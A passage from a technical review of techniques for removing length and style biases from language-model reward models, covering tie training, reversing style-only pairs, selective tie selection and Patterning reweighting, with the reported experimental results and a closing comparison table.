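where m is the first response's lead in score. This loss is smallest when m is zero, so training pushes the two scores together. Since the responses are equally good, the lead comes entirely from surface features, and the model can remove it only by putting less weight on them. The weight on quality stays the same because quality doesn't differ within the pair.

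This works without anyone naming the surface features, because a coin flip is unrelated to every property of the text. It corrects for length, tone and anything else that differs between the responses. But the ties have to vary. Suppose a reward model adds a point for a list and subtracts a point for a joke. If one response in a tie has both and the other has neither, the model already scores them equally and the tie corrects nothing. Other ties, in which the responses differ only by a list or only by a joke, would expose both biases.

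Under the assumptions of their theorem, and with surface features that all vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues derive a limit on how much spurious weight remains. If ties make up a share s of the data, the remaining fraction is at most

(1 − s) / [(1 − s) + s·k],

where k is the variance of the surface differences among the ties divided by their variance in the ordinary pairs. With 30% ties and k = 1, up to 70% of the weight can remain. With k = 5, it is at most 32%. Ties with large surface differences are therefore worth much more than ties between similar responses. The weight reaches zero only if the dataset consists entirely of ties, and such a dataset would teach nothing about quality.

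The main language-model experiment uses Llama-3.2-1B and the hotel recommendations described earlier. Moya and colleagues built "informative" ties from hotels that were nearly equal in value but very different in irrelevant details. They also tried ties with little contrast in those details.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
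| Plus 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| Plus 30% low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% without lowering it on familiar data. The model with ties had more training data than the model without, but the two kinds of tie came in equal amounts, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point difference between the two kinds. A model that completely ignored the irrelevant details would probably score about the same in all three columns. The remaining differences suggest either that the model still relies on those details somewhat or that the tests differ in difficulty.

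In a second experiment, a small neural network had about 25% accuracy under a reversed correlation, and adding more ordinary pairs did not improve it. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy reached about 70%.

Both experiments had a formula for quality, so the researchers could find ties by calculation. Real preference data has no such formula, and Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties at scale as an open problem. Ties need not be exact, since near-ties have a similar effect, but a systematic error is more dangerous. Suppose a judge treats 100 extra words as worth one point of quality. Its "ties" will then pair an answer with one that is a point worse but 100 words longer. Training on these pairs with random labels makes the two scores equal, which happens when the reward model also treats 100 extra words as worth one point. The reward model would then have the judge's length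 bias.

For facts and maths, gold answers can avoid this problem because a checker can confirm that both responses are right. But one correct answer may still explain its reasoning better than the other, so this approach works only if the dataset is mainly meant to teach correctness.

### Finding ties in existing data

Some datasets already contain ties that are labeled as if one response were better. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a judge to find pairs that differed only in style, then reversed their labels to cancel the effect of the average style difference. Assigning those labels at random would only have reduced the effect.

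They also compared reversing these pairs with dropping them, which is close to the choice between across-pair balancing and filtering. The test consisted of multiple-choice questions about stories the model had already trained on. Accuracy started at 56.2%. Reversing the pairs raised it to 59.2%, while dropping them lowered it to 55.8%.

However, the run without the style-only pairs used twice the learning rate. At that rate, the version with reversed pairs reached only 56.6%, which leaves a difference of 0.8 points between the two. Repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that reversing the pairs is better than dropping them.

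The evidence against leaving such pairs unchanged is much stronger. On questions about facts that change over time, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Ordinary DPO on all the pairs lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8%, while DPO with the reversed pairs raised it to 98.2%.

### Choosing ties under a budget

Ties differ in how much they teach. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues propose a cheap way to choose among them:

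1. Train a model on the ordinary pairs.
2. Build a pool of candidate ties by changing the surface features of the preferred responses.
3. Measure the difference between the scores that the model gives to the two responses in each tie.
4. Keep the ties with the largest differences, label them at random and train a new model on them together with the ordinary pairs.

A large difference shows that surface features strongly affect the model's scores. Moya and colleagues prove that this choice gives the largest expected reduction in bias among methods that use only the scores, if the surface differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary pairs. The proof covers small amounts of tie data, where the effects of different ties add together.

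They tested the method on the hotel task and on a safety task in which the safe response usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1% for selected ties and 74.6% for random ones, and on the safety task it was 68.4% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones. A method that needs more computation, because it also estimates the direction of each tie's effect, did about as well on the hotel task and worse on the safety task.

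These experiments gave up one advantage of tie training. To build the pool, the researchers had to know which hotel details were irrelevant, or that emojis were the confound. Selection could also make bad ties more harmful. If the responses in a few candidate pairs accidentally differ in quality, a good model will score them very differently, and step 4 will pick those pairs first. Random labels on them would then teach the model to ignore quality. Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties and the size of the budget to later work.

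### Reweighting pairs by their effect

Propensity weights depend on how well surface features predict the label. Patterning instead weights each pair by its estimated effect on the behaviour of a trained reward model. *Patterning in Practice* applied it to about 74,500 Skywork pairs and a 9B reward model. The method has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data well.
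3. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit this pair better also do better on the easy, normal and hard items of RM-Bench. If they do better on hard items, giving the pair more weight should help with hard items.
4. Calculate the smallest change in weights that should make the model worse on easy items, where style helps, and better on hard items, where it misleads.
5. Retrain with the new weights. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its labels and use the weight without the minus sign.

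About 5% of the pairs had their labels swapped. Over five runs, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard items and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so the reward model relied less on style without getting better at judging answers overall. In chat, accuracy on hard items rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but in code it stayed at 29%.

The largest side effect was on safety prompts that deserve an answer, where accuracy on the easy items fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. The longer response should win in these pairs, so correcting for length can easily remove a useful signal. Length balancing could do similar damage because it drops longer winners regardless of why they won.

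A second version used separate targets for each domain. It gained 10.2 points on hard items, less than the first version, and raised the overall average by 1.7 points. But it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the first version.

RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, but the weights of the first version mainly corrected for length. Among pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, the weights had almost no correlation with lists or headers. This check used caliper matching to analyse the weights rather than to build a training set.

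The weights can be reused across models. Those calculated for the 9B model also reduced the bias in 2B and 27B models from the same family and, to some extent, in a Llama model. The main weakness is that the method needs a benchmark that measures the bias. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the main result, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

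### Combinations and comparisons

Crome is the best-tested combination because its ablations compare rewrites alone with rewrites plus several kinds of tie. Its comparison with RRM is the only one here that tests two of these methods on the same data. Kim and colleagues combined length rewrites with content rewrites, and Zhang and colleagues combined balanced sampling with a length penalty.

No published experiment seems to combine matching with tie training or compare matching with any of the newer methods on the same pairs. In 2024, Liu and colleagues listed building pairs with matched surface features as future work.

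The linear model suggests that matching and ties would work well together, because ties can shrink a length preference that matched pairs leave in place. The ties could come from the pairs that a caliper rejects. In a maths dataset, for example, a pair with two correct answers of very different lengths can't be used as a match but might work as a tie. This is an extrapolation, and a test would need a control with the same number of pairs.

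| Method | Original pairs lost | Must someone name the confound? | New text needed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-pair matching by filtering | Often many | Yes | No | Olmo 3 used a length caliper; its makers describe the effects only in words |
| Across-pair balancing | At least 11% to 26% in the main length experiments | Yes | No | Removed the length correlation on two of three datasets; mixed results for trained models |
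| Length and content rewrites | Replaced by pairs with rewrites | Yes | Yes | Length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%, but reward model accuracy stayed near chance |
| RRM | None | No | No | RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2% |
| Crome | None | No, but someone must describe quality | Yes | RewardBench accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8% |
| Tie training | None | No, but the pairs must be equal in quality | Usually | Reversed-correlation accuracy rose from 64% to 87% on an artificial task |
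| Selective Tie Learning | None | Yes, in the experiments so far | Yes | 92% on hotels with 500 ties, against 75% for random ties |
| Reversing style-only pairs | None, but many labels change | No | No | Accuracy on changing facts rose from 88.5% to 98.2% |
| Patterning | None, but about 5% of labels change | No, but a benchmark must measure the bias | No | Up 14 points on hard items, down 14 on easy ones |
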